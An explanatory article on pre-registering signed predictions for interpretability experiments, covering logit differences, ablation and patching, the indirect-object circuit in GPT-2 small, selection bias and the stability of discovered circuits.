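# Pre-registering predictions for interpretability experiments

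## Interventions, logit differences and the focal case

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain what a neural network does by studying the computation inside it. They pick a behaviour of a language model, look for the internal parts that produce it, and test their explanation by changing those parts and seeing how the output changes. Pre-registering a prediction means recording, with a date, the expected change in the output before anyone runs the experiment.

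Pre-registration is often needed because a hypothesis came from a single striking prompt. The prompt or behaviour that first suggests a hypothesis is called its focal case. For example, a researcher might see a model do something odd on one prompt, search the internals, and find a component that is unusually active there. If switching the component off on the same prompt weakens the behaviour, that is only weak evidence for the explanation, because the researcher picked the component from thousands of candidates for how it behaved on that prompt, and worded the explanation to fit. An explanation can fit its focal case exactly without predicting anything about other prompts.

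### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so each token's probability depends on every token's logit.

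Between the text and the logits lies a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that is tiny by present standards but still a common test bed, has 12 of them. At each token position the model carries a list of 768 numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads, 12 to a layer in GPT-2 small, move information between positions: a head gives a weight to each token so far (it "attends" to the ones with high weight) and copies material from them. The layer's other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a sum:

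$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial encoding of the token, $L$ is the number of layers, and each term is what one layer's heads or MLP added. A final matrix converts $h_L$ into logits. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask what the output would be without a particular head.

Heads are coarse units, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are patterns in the activations, often directions in the residual stream, that correspond to one concept. To find them, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. One widely used autoencoder for GPT-2 small has 24,576 entries to represent the 768 numbers at each position. The entries have no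 names, so another language model usually labels each one based on the passages where that entry is most active, and these labels can be wrong.

### Ways to intervene

An intervention is a deliberate change to this internal activity during a run. The crudest kind is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to 0. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because 0 is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Their reference prompts each contained three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a head was outputting a name, but not which name.

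Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different prompt. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), moving an activation from the normal run into a corrupted one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary.

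Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, or subtracts it, for instance to make the model more or less likely to refuse a request.

Direct logit attribution estimates how much one component added to a given logit, without changing anything in the model. It multiplies what the component wrote into the residual stream by the final matrix. This needs only one ordinary run, so generating hypotheses this way takes little compute. The result is only an estimate because a normalisation step comes before the final matrix. It also leaves out the component's effects through later components, which have to be tested with an intervention.

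### The logit difference and the intervention effect

To measure an intervention, a researcher fixes two possible next tokens in advance, the contrast tokens $A$ and $B$, and subtracts one logit from the other:

$$LD(x) = \text{logit}_A(x) - \text{logit}_B(x)$$

The intervention effect on prompt $x$ is the logit difference with the intervention minus the logit difference without it:

$$\Delta(x) = LD_{\text{with}}(x) - LD_{\text{without}}(x)$$

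*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) includes the prompt "When Alice and Bob went to the store ...". The sensible next word is Bob, so $A$ is Bob and $B$ is Alice. The logits below are made up for illustration.

| Run | Logit for Bob | Logit for Alice | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 14.2 | 10.7 | 3.5 |
| One head ablated | 12.9 | 10.9 | 2.0 |

The effect is 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5. The ratio of two tokens' softmax probabilities is $e$ to the power of their logit difference, so Bob goes from about 33 times as likely as Alice to about 7 times.

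The order of subtraction needs stating every time. Both Erramilli and Barez and colleagues subtract the changed run from the ordinary run, the reverse of the order used here, and would report the same result as +1.5. A forecast that the effect "will be positive" is therefore useless without the formula.

The logit difference has some advantages over the plain probability of the right answer. An intervention that makes names in general more likely, raising the logits for Bob and Alice equally, leaves the difference unchanged. Most patching effects also add up roughly linearly in logits, whereas probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and flattens them elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the measure partly because it can detect components that work against the correct answer, of which GPT-2 small has several.

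### Indirect object identification

The Alice-and-Bob prompt is an example of a task called indirect object identification. Two people appear in the first clause, one of them gives something away in the second, and the model should name the other. Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit difference averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The circuit they found, meaning the set of components that together produce the behaviour, has 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this to turn attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name.

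The three heads in that last group, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, are the Name Movers. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. On the example prompt, they attend from the final position to Bob and raise the logit for that name. When the researchers patched the direct path from each of these heads to the logits, using activations from sentences with other names, the logit difference fell sharply. It rose when they did the same with 10.7 and 11.10, the Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which reduces its training loss when it is wrong.

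Removing a Name Mover lowers the logit difference and removing a Negative Name Mover raises it, so the signs look easy to forecast so far. When the researchers ablated all three Name Movers at once, however, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, or about 0.2 logits on the average of 3.56, which surprised them. Other heads had compensated for the loss. The researchers labelled eight of these Backup Name Movers, though they acknowledged that the cut-off for the group was arbitrary. The Negative Name Movers also changed. They lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it.

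Anyone who had forecast a collapse would have predicted the correct sign but badly overestimated the size of the effect. A small effect is poor evidence that the ablated heads had no role. The sign of a head's contribution can depend on what else the experimenter has removed, so a forecast has to specify the whole intervention.

### How a focal case misleads

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, describe nearly accepting a false explanation of failures on this same task. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were more active on the failures. The top feature, whose label concerned cryptographic keys, was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. It was barely active unless the object changing hands was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object and on 19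 of the other 255. The false explanation was that the word "keys" activates a cryptography concept, which then interferes with finding the name.

If that explanation were right, removing the feature should have raised accuracy on the 45 prompts. Instead, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. The researchers then drew four new sets of prompts. The problem with "the keys" recurred in all four, with failure rates of 75% or more, but the original feature ranked first in none of them. This suggests that the behaviour was real but that at least the simplest version of the mechanism was an artefact of the original sample. Ablating one feature at one layer does not rule out a cause in an earlier layer or one spread over several features.

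The choice of measure may also help explain why Moghadasi and Ghaderi's model scores 79.7% on a task where Wang and colleagues report 99.3%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a success only if the right name was the first word the model produced. A continuation such as "gave the keys to the" would count as a failure even if the right name's logit were far above the wrong name's. Measuring the logit difference between the two names would have distinguished such cases from those where the wrong name had the higher logit.

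A single prompt can also mislead about a component that really does matter. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt and grouped the circuits by similarity. Those of GPT-2 small split cleanly by the order of the names. Name Mover 9.9 appears in both groups, but the signals that direct its attention are very different. When the giver comes first, as in "Alice and Bob", four earlier heads mark the other name with a feature labelled as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 picks that name up. With "Bob and Alice" the right answer is still Bob, but he is no longer second, and the circuit relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A researcher who had studied only the first prompt could conclude that 9.9 looks for the second name. The conclusion fits its focal case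 and fails on the nearest variant. (The labels come from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.)

An intervention can have a large effect in the expected direction even when the explanation being tested is wrong. Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to find a single direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers. Patching along it changed the model's answers as though it stored the positions of the names, yet according to Wang and colleagues' analysis, that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. The direction combined a component that differs between prompts but doesn't affect the output with one that can affect the output but normally stays the same across prompts. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the first component to activate the second, so the output changes through a pathway that is inactive without the intervention.

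The indirect-object circuit did better when Wang and colleagues tested it on a different kind of sentence from those they had found it in. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it perform worse. They inserted a middle sentence that mentioned the indirect object again. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name had the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control set, the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, which should do no harm if the explanation is right, and the logit difference was 3.64. They concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit. Still, the explanation implied different results for two very similar sets of prompts, and both results matched.

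Three safeguards build this kind of risk into an experiment. The first is a signed forecast, written before the run, of whether the intervention effect will be positive, negative or near zero. It catches an explanation that would otherwise be adjusted to fit any result. The second is a set of hard-negative prompts, which closely resemble the focal case but for which the hypothesis predicts no effect or the opposite effect. They catch an intervention that changes the output whether or not the proposed mechanism is at work. The third is a separate set of test prompts, on which nobody sees results until the predictions are locked. They catch an explanation that holds only on the development prompts, which the researcher could explore freely while choosing components, tokens and thresholds.

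## Why a prediction fitted to the result is weak evidence

Statisticians distinguish exploratory work, which uses data to find a hypothesis, from confirmatory work, which uses data to test one. Science needs both. John Tukey, who championed exploratory work, asked in 1969, "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" In interpretability, nearly every hypothesis begins with someone looking through activations for something odd, which is a sensible way to start. It becomes a problem when the researcher offers the same activations as evidence for the hypothesis they suggested. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, call this double dipping and trace complaints about it to the 1940s.

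### Choosing and testing on the same data

Suppose a model has 200 attention heads, and none of them affects the logit difference for some task. A researcher ablates each head on a batch of prompts and averages its effect over the prompts. The averages won't be exactly zero, because prompts vary. Say the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average, is 0.1 logits, and the errors for different heads are independent. A head picked in advance will usually show an effect between −0.2 and 0.2 logits. But the researcher looks at the head with the largest effect. The largest of 200 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.746 on average, so the top head will show an effect of about 0.27 logits.

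The write-up can look sound. An effect of 0.27 with a standard error of 0.1 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.47 and a p-value of about 0.7%, so a single head with no true effect would land at least this far from zero 0.7% of the time. But if the researcher ablates the same head on fresh prompts, the expected effect is zero, because the chance errors that ranked it first do not carry over, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

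How much this matters depends on the strength of the real effects. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues with no real effects, an ordinary 90% interval around the winning candidate contained the true value in fewer than 1% of 2,000 data sets. With strong effects, it did so 89% of the time, because the same candidate won nearly every time and luck had little influence on the choice. Fresh prompts are needed to show that a head with a measured effect of 0.27 logits matters, but not for a head whose true effect is 3 logits.

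A researcher can also set a stricter threshold for the head with the largest measured effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of heads, which raises the threshold in this example from about 0.20 logits to about 0.37. It works only if everyone knows that 200 heads were compared, and it gives less protection when the wrong head has the largest measured effect. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one real effect, four standard errors in size, among many null ones. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the true value of the top candidate 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when that candidate was a null one that ranked first by chance. Ordinary intervals never contained it in those cases. Testing the selected head on separate data avoids the problem.

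Researchers can double dip without picking the strongest result, by grouping data by a baseline and then measuring change from that same baseline. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no average change in firing rate after manipulating a group of neurons, then split the neurons by baseline activity. The neurons with low baselines then seem to respond by firing more, but some had low baselines only by chance and would have risen anyway. An interpretability researcher who sorts prompts by their original logit difference runs a similar risk. The intervention effect is calculated by subtracting that original value, so almost any intervention that scrambles the output will appear to help the prompts that started low.

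Few people double dip deliberately. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, it often happens over months, as researchers alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they no longer know which came first.

The best-known demonstration also comes from neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In the standard analysis, some regions appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because a great many regions were tested without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. Correlating its activations, layer by layer, with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews produced nominally significant results. A correction for multiple tests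 should remove those results, but it would not remove another from the same network. A probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, did better than guessing at the sentiment of sentences left out of its training. Even a random network's activations contain some information about the words it was given, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the probe that the network computes sentiment. Running the same probe on trained and random networks would expose this mistake, whereas testing it on more new sentences would not.

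### Forty ways to analyse one question

The choice of head is one of many. Someone who wants to know whether a component matters for indirect object identification has to settle at least these:

| Choice | Options that a careful researcher could defend |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Names in either order; one sentence template or several |
| Contrast tokens | The right name against the repeated name, or against all other names |
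| Position | The final token, or the second mention of the repeated name |
| Ablation type | Zero, mean, or an activation from another prompt |
| Metric | Logit difference, probability of the right name, or accuracy |
| Threshold | The top three heads, the top ten, or every head above a fixed effect |
| Layer | A single layer, a range, or each layer separately |

Three options for each choice would make 3⁷, or 2,187, analyses of one question. Nobody runs them all, but a researcher may well try a few dozen over the course of a project. If there is no true effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one success in 40 independent analyses is

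$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure would be between 5% and 87%. A reader who sees only the successful analysis can't tell whether others were tried, a problem psychologists call undisclosed analytic flexibility.

The record has to specify the analysis as well as the predicted sign. If it specifies only the sign, half of the false positives will still match the prediction, so the chance of at least one apparent success among the 40 falls only to 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%.

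If a researcher chooses a test after seeing the data, its p-value can be invalid even if they ran no other test. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises this argument, known as the garden of forking paths. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* retells an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, in which a social scientist predicts that Democrats will do better on a maths test set in a healthcare context and Republicans on one about the military. If the effect shows up only in men, the researcher can explain that men may be more ideological, and if it shows up only in women, that women may be more sensitive to context. Interpretability researchers can similarly explain an effect at the final token by saying that the model predicts the name there, or an effect at the repeated name by saying that the model detects the repetition there.

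Researchers in other fields have measured how much such choices change results. Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave many teams the same data and question, and the differences they could identify between the teams' analyses explained only 2.6% of the variance in the results, according to *ForkSCOPE*. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) ran 1,755 alternative analyses of published studies in economics, finance and other fields, and counted a conclusion as surviving if it kept its published sign and stayed significant. Some conclusions survived every analysis and others survived none. Effects kept their sign more often than their significance. In one randomised economics study, the effect kept its sign in 77% of the alternatives but was significant in none.

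AI agents now make it easy to analyze the same data in many ways. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts with identical data and an identical hypothesis reached conflicting conclusions, and explicit or repeated encouragement could shift those conclusions substantially. An interpretability team that has agents run its ablations can get through 40 analyses quickly, and its instructions to the agents are another choice to disclose.

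### Circuits as estimates

Circuit-finding software makes many of the choices in the table at once. A typical algorithm scores every edge (a connection that carries one component's output to another) by how much the model's output changes when that edge is patched. It averages the scores over a set of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats the resulting circuit as a statistical estimate, which would have come out differently with different prompts.

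To measure how much the circuits differed, they redrew the prompt set 100 times by sampling from it with replacement, and ran the full search each time. They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. It averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share roughly 72 of every 100 edges.

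Part of the variation was in the model. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With a popular fast approximation, the variation exceeded the average. Changing the algorithm's settings could change the circuit more than changing the data did. On one small Llama model, some settings produced circuits with an index below 0.1 against the median circuit, although those circuits had only 9 to 17 edges, so replacing a few could lower the index a lot.

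Better methods can remove some of this variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how the algorithm weighs each step between the corrupted and the ordinary prompt. The resulting circuits were at least as stable under resampling, and often more stable, with no loss of accuracy. But they could not remove the dependence on wording. On subject-verb agreement, which involves choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are", GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups with almost no shared edges, depending on the sentence template. Franco and colleagues' split by name order is another example of this dependence. Averaging over one template does not show what happens on another, so a prediction has to name the templates it covers.

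### *Explanation Multiplicity*

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analysis more widely than any other study discussed here. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. A circuit is useful documentation only if a second competent analyst would produce a compatible one. Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and registered the plan before the main run.

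The plan covered every combination of seven choices: the search objective (the quantity that the search optimises), the ablation type, the source of replacement activations, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed on the software library's standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and main location in the model (early, middle or late layers).

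Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of analyses, was that the circuit is large and mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it is small and mainly in the late layers. Regardless of size, 47.9% of analyses placed the circuit mainly in the early layers and 43.6% mainly in the late layers. A researcher could therefore have reported either location and cited a published precedent for every setting used.

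Agreeing on a single setting did little to help:

| Restriction | Pairs of analyses that disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Same prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Same ablation type | 70.1% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Size left out, and only circuits of equal size compared | 27.1% |

The last row is the fairest measure of disagreement about location. The threshold rule admitted circuits with 10 to 10,000 edges, and much of the headline figure comes from comparing very small circuits with very large ones. Even 27.1% is above the 20% limit Mahale set in advance, but it is better than chance, since random circuits of matched sizes disagreed about location in 38.2% of pairs.

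Registering the plan did not prevent Mahale from choosing a bad measure. The planned comparison with random circuits pooled all sizes, and the discovered circuits looked less stable than the random ones, with 73.2% disagreement against 67.7%. The result reversed when circuits of the same size were compared, because very large random circuits touch every component and so always yield the same statement. Mahale reported both the planned result and the breakdown by size that undermines it, and readers could check the report against the public plan.

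The 73% figure may not apply to published research. The study covers one small model and one task. The threshold rule discarded analyses unevenly, so a single metric accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits, up from 25% in the original design. The grid also gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas researchers favour some settings over others.

### Different edges, same behaviour

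One reply to Mahale is that circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where they held the method fixed and varied the inputs. They used a copying task in which the model reads a string of unrelated words, followed by the first five again, and should continue with the word that came next the first time. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control set. Three fresh draws per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

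The structural results alone would have made it plausible that the models have extra machinery for rare words. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. In the four larger models, rare words also had larger circuits.

That explanation implies that edges found only for one band should mainly help with that band. Makou and colleagues tested this prediction by adding each band's own edges to the core that all the circuits shared. The edges improved accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Also, almost none of the band-specific edges reappeared in all three draws. For every model but the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strictly shared core lacked.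 Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization. The band-specific edges still helped slightly more on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. That advantage vanished under zero ablation, but the larger models could barely do the task with that method, so the comparison is weak evidence about them.

A null result like this could also come from a test that never detects anything. To rule that out, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised table, depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. In all six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks where they are cleanly separated.

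In both studies, the edge list from a single run is poor evidence of a particular mechanism, but their results differ on whether the alternative circuits are interchangeable. Except in the smallest model, Makou and colleagues' circuits matched in whether they answered correctly on 78% to 93% of examples. Mahale's matched on 60%, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.015. Kappa measures agreement beyond what the circuits' success rates would produce by chance. Mahale takes this as refuting the idea that circuit discovery samples from a set of equivalent circuits.

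The difference in design explains some of this. Makou and colleagues used one algorithm, with a threshold chosen to keep each circuit accurate. A third of Mahale's circuits had just ten edges, and the smallest ones were right only about half the time, so they had little shared behaviour to agree on. At the largest sizes, Mahale's raw agreement reached 92%, similar to Makou and colleagues' figures, while kappa stayed below 0.05. Changing the input words within a fixed procedure therefore seems to produce circuits that take different routes to the same behaviour, while changing the procedure can produce circuits that behave differently. Neither study ran the other's design, so differences in model and task could also be responsible.

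### Prediction and accommodation

One reasonable objection is that timing shouldn't matter, because when someone thought of an explanation has no bearing on the model or on whether the explanation fits the data. For example, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein's general relativity later explained the drift, and physicists rightly took this as strong evidence for the theory.

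Philosophers call fitting an explanation to known data accommodation. Because of Mercury's orbit, most of them accept that whether the data came before the theory does not itself matter. According to Choi, the more widely accepted distinction is whether the data were used to build the theory, and Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit to build general relativity. Few philosophers now hold that accommodated data provide no support. The usual, weaker view is that successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or a demanding test.

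Bayes' rule shows what a demanding test adds. The odds that an explanation is true change according to

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result fits} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{result fits} \mid \text{false})}$$

If a researcher will keep adjusting an explanation until it fits the result, it will fit whether or not it is true, so the fit doesn't change the odds that the explanation is true. Now suppose the researcher predicts the sign of an effect on a new prompt before running the experiment, and that a true explanation gets the sign right 90% of the time and a false one 50%. A correct prediction multiplies the odds by 1.8. This raises an explanation that started with a 10% chance of being true to only 17%, so a single correct sign is weak evidence even when it was predicted in advance. Four correct predictions on independent prompts would raise the chance to 54%.

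In an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, which Choi discusses, someone flips a coin 99 times, with no visible pattern. Peter correctly predicted every flip in advance, while Adel wrote down each result after seeing it. Both now predict that the next flip will be heads. Their complete lists are identical, but it would be reasonable to trust Peter more, because his record suggests that he has some reliable way of knowing. By the same reasoning, a researcher's past forecasts are evidence of how reliable the next one is, provided the record includes the failures.

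Marc Lange, another philosopher, changed the example so that the 99 flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. Adel's forecast for the hundredth flip is then as good as Peter's, because the pattern is so simple that it hardly matters whether anyone predicted it. Prediction also adds little when an effect is far too large for selection to explain, or when nobody needed the data to arrive at the explanation. For instance, if a head's weights alone imply that it copies names, old patching results can test that claim, as long as nobody adjusted the claim to match them. But this is hard to verify, because in a young field with many plausible mechanisms, a researcher can nearly always find a theoretical reason for a choice that the data suggested.

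Finnur Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction, because people who have committed to a result are under pressure to manipulate the data, unlike people who will accept whatever they find. Choi replies that a registered analysis plan removes most of that temptation, but acknowledges that the evidence on how well registration works in practice is disputed.

Successful forecasts also don't help a researcher choose between explanations that imply the same results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which careful statistics can reduce, from non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well. Networks often contain several pathways that can each produce a behaviour on their own, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. If two explanations both imply that ablating head 9.9 lowers the logit difference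 on every test prompt, even a hundred correct forecasts of that result won't favour one over the other. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find a prompt or an intervention for which they imply different results.

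## Choosing contrast tokens and writing a signed forecast

Almost any result would fit the hypothesis "Head 9.9 helps GPT-2 small choose the right name." If ablating the head lowers the logit difference, the head was helping. If the difference doesn't change, backup heads could have taken over. If it rises, the head could have been hedging, as the Negative Name Movers may do. A forecast that can fail has to state which two tokens to compare, what to change and at which position, which way the logit difference will move and how far, and what result would count against the hypothesis. The tokens have to be chosen first because they determine what the logit difference measures.

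### Choosing the two tokens

A logit difference compares scores at one position, so each answer should be a single token. For longer answers, such as some country names, *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the first token of each. This fails for pairs like "United States" and "United Kingdom", which start with the same token, so the difference is always zero. Picking a task whose answers are all single tokens is easier. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement, with 180 verb pairs in which every form is one token. Spaces also affect which token to choose. For example, GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Bob" with and without a leading space, and the one with the space is the natural continuation of "gave a book to".

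The tokens should also be about equally common and have the same grammatical form. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) warns that a model might prefer singular verbs regardless of the subject because singular forms are more frequent. It would then look competent on every sentence with a singular subject. The intervention effect is a change, so a constant preference for one token cancels out. But an ablation can remove the information the model was using and make it fall back on the more common token, which does affect the measured change.

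To guard against this, a researcher can make each token the correct answer on half of the prompts. If a head carries information about who received the book, ablating it should shrink the correct name's lead both when the answer is Bob and when it is Alice. If the ablation just makes the model favour Bob, the lead will grow when the answer is Bob and shrink when it is Alice.

Both tokens should be words the model might produce at that point. Comparing "Bob" with "banana" would mostly measure whether the model expects a name. Models can also do worse on unlikely words, as *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) found for subject-verb agreement. In one type of sentence, GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, preferred the correct verb form 89% of the time on the few hand-picked verbs in the standard test, but only 65% of the time across 1,265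 verbs. Yet 96% of the probability it gave to forms of those 1,265 verbs went to correct ones, because it usually gets agreement right for the verbs it is likely to use and does much worse on the rest. A forecast about "verb agreement" could therefore pass or fail depending on the verbs, so the record has to list them or give the rule for selecting them.

The hypothesised computation must also treat the two tokens differently. The Alice-and-Bob prompt contains both names, so comparing them tests whether a component distinguishes between them. To test whether a head copies names from the prompt at all, a name that isn't in the prompt, such as Carol, would be a better contrast token. The same ablation could have a large effect with one pair and none with the other, and both results would be correct.

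### Fixed, recomputed and averaged rivals

With a fixed contrast token, the experiment measures the same quantity before and after the intervention, which makes the forecast easy to check. But a third token can become the model's top prediction without affecting the result.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this by recomputing the rival each time. They studied how GPT-2 small completes three-letter acronyms, and subtracted the highest logit among the other 25 capital letters from the correct letter's logit. The difference is positive only when the correct letter beats all the others, so it is a good measure of how well the model does the task.

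It is harder to forecast, however, because the rival can change. Suppose the right letter has a logit of 12, P has 9 and R has 8.5 (invented numbers), and an intervention lowers P by 3 and does nothing else. The effect is +3 if P is kept as the rival, but only +0.5 if the rival is recomputed, because R replaces P. The highest of 25 noisy logits also tends to rise as the noise grows, so an intervention that adds equally strong noise to every letter's logit will usually produce a negative effect, whether or not it affected the proposed mechanism.

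Papers use "logit difference" both for comparisons with a wrong token chosen in advance and for comparisons with the strongest wrong token. Wang and colleagues always subtract the logit of the repeated name, whereas Mechanistic Validity's online guide *D02 — Logit Diff Recovery* uses the "strongest distractor". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of why models miscount letters, compares the right count with the two most probable wrong tokens. Anyone using this last measure in a forecast should pick the two wrong tokens from the ordinary run and use the same two throughout.

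Some behaviours have no natural pair of answers. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave models short film reviews ending in "Conclusion: This movie is". Many words could follow, so they averaged over five positive ones, such as "great" and "perfect", and five negative ones, such as "terrible" and "disgusting":

$$LD = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left[\text{logit}(t_i^{\text{positive}}) - \text{logit}(t_i^{\text{negative}})\right]$$

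The average depends less on any one word, but it counts each word equally, however unlikely the model is to use it. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements, instead adds up the probabilities within each set before taking logarithms, so the most likely words have the most influence. One set contains "Acceptable" and "Yes", and the other contains "Unacceptable" and "No", all with their lower-case forms.

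The two methods can give very different results. Suppose an intervention lowers the logit of "disgusting" by 5 and changes nothing else. The average rises by 1. If "disgusting" started with only 1% of the negative set's probability, the summed version rises by about 0.01. A forecast about what the model will write should use sums, but the average is better for a claim that a component raises positive words in general.

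### When the rival moves instead

A difference can grow in several ways. The logits below are invented. They start from the ordinary run in the first section's example and also include the logit for "the".

| Run | Bob | Alice | "the" | Logit difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 14.2 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 3.5 | |
| Right name rises | 15.2 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| Rival falls | 14.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 4.5 | +1.0 |
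| Both fall | 12.2 | 7.7 | 12.8 | 4.5 | +1.0 |

All three interventions have an effect of +1.0, but only one of them promotes Bob, and after the last one the model's top prediction is "the". A forecast that the head "boosts the right name" would get the sign right in all three cases but misdescribe what happened in two of them.

Reporting both logits separates these cases, with one complication. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single raw logit has no fixed zero point. Researchers can report log-probabilities or first subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. (Mechanistic Validity recommends that subtraction as a check on the logit difference itself, but there it does nothing, because the average cancels.)

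*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favoured the false answer over the true one in 96% of them. Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, worked strongly against the false answer. These are the Negative Name Movers from indirect object identification. With Apple as $A$ and Google as $B$, both heads raise the logit difference, so one could easily conclude that they recall facts.

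The separate logits ruled out recall. Both heads attended to the false answer and lowered its logit. Their contributions to it, −1.13 and −1.05, were the lowest of any heads in the network, while their contributions to the true answer were below the average for their layers. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share of prompts where the true answer won from 4% to 50%. This effect was large and in the expected direction, but it was not evidence that the heads recalled the true answer.

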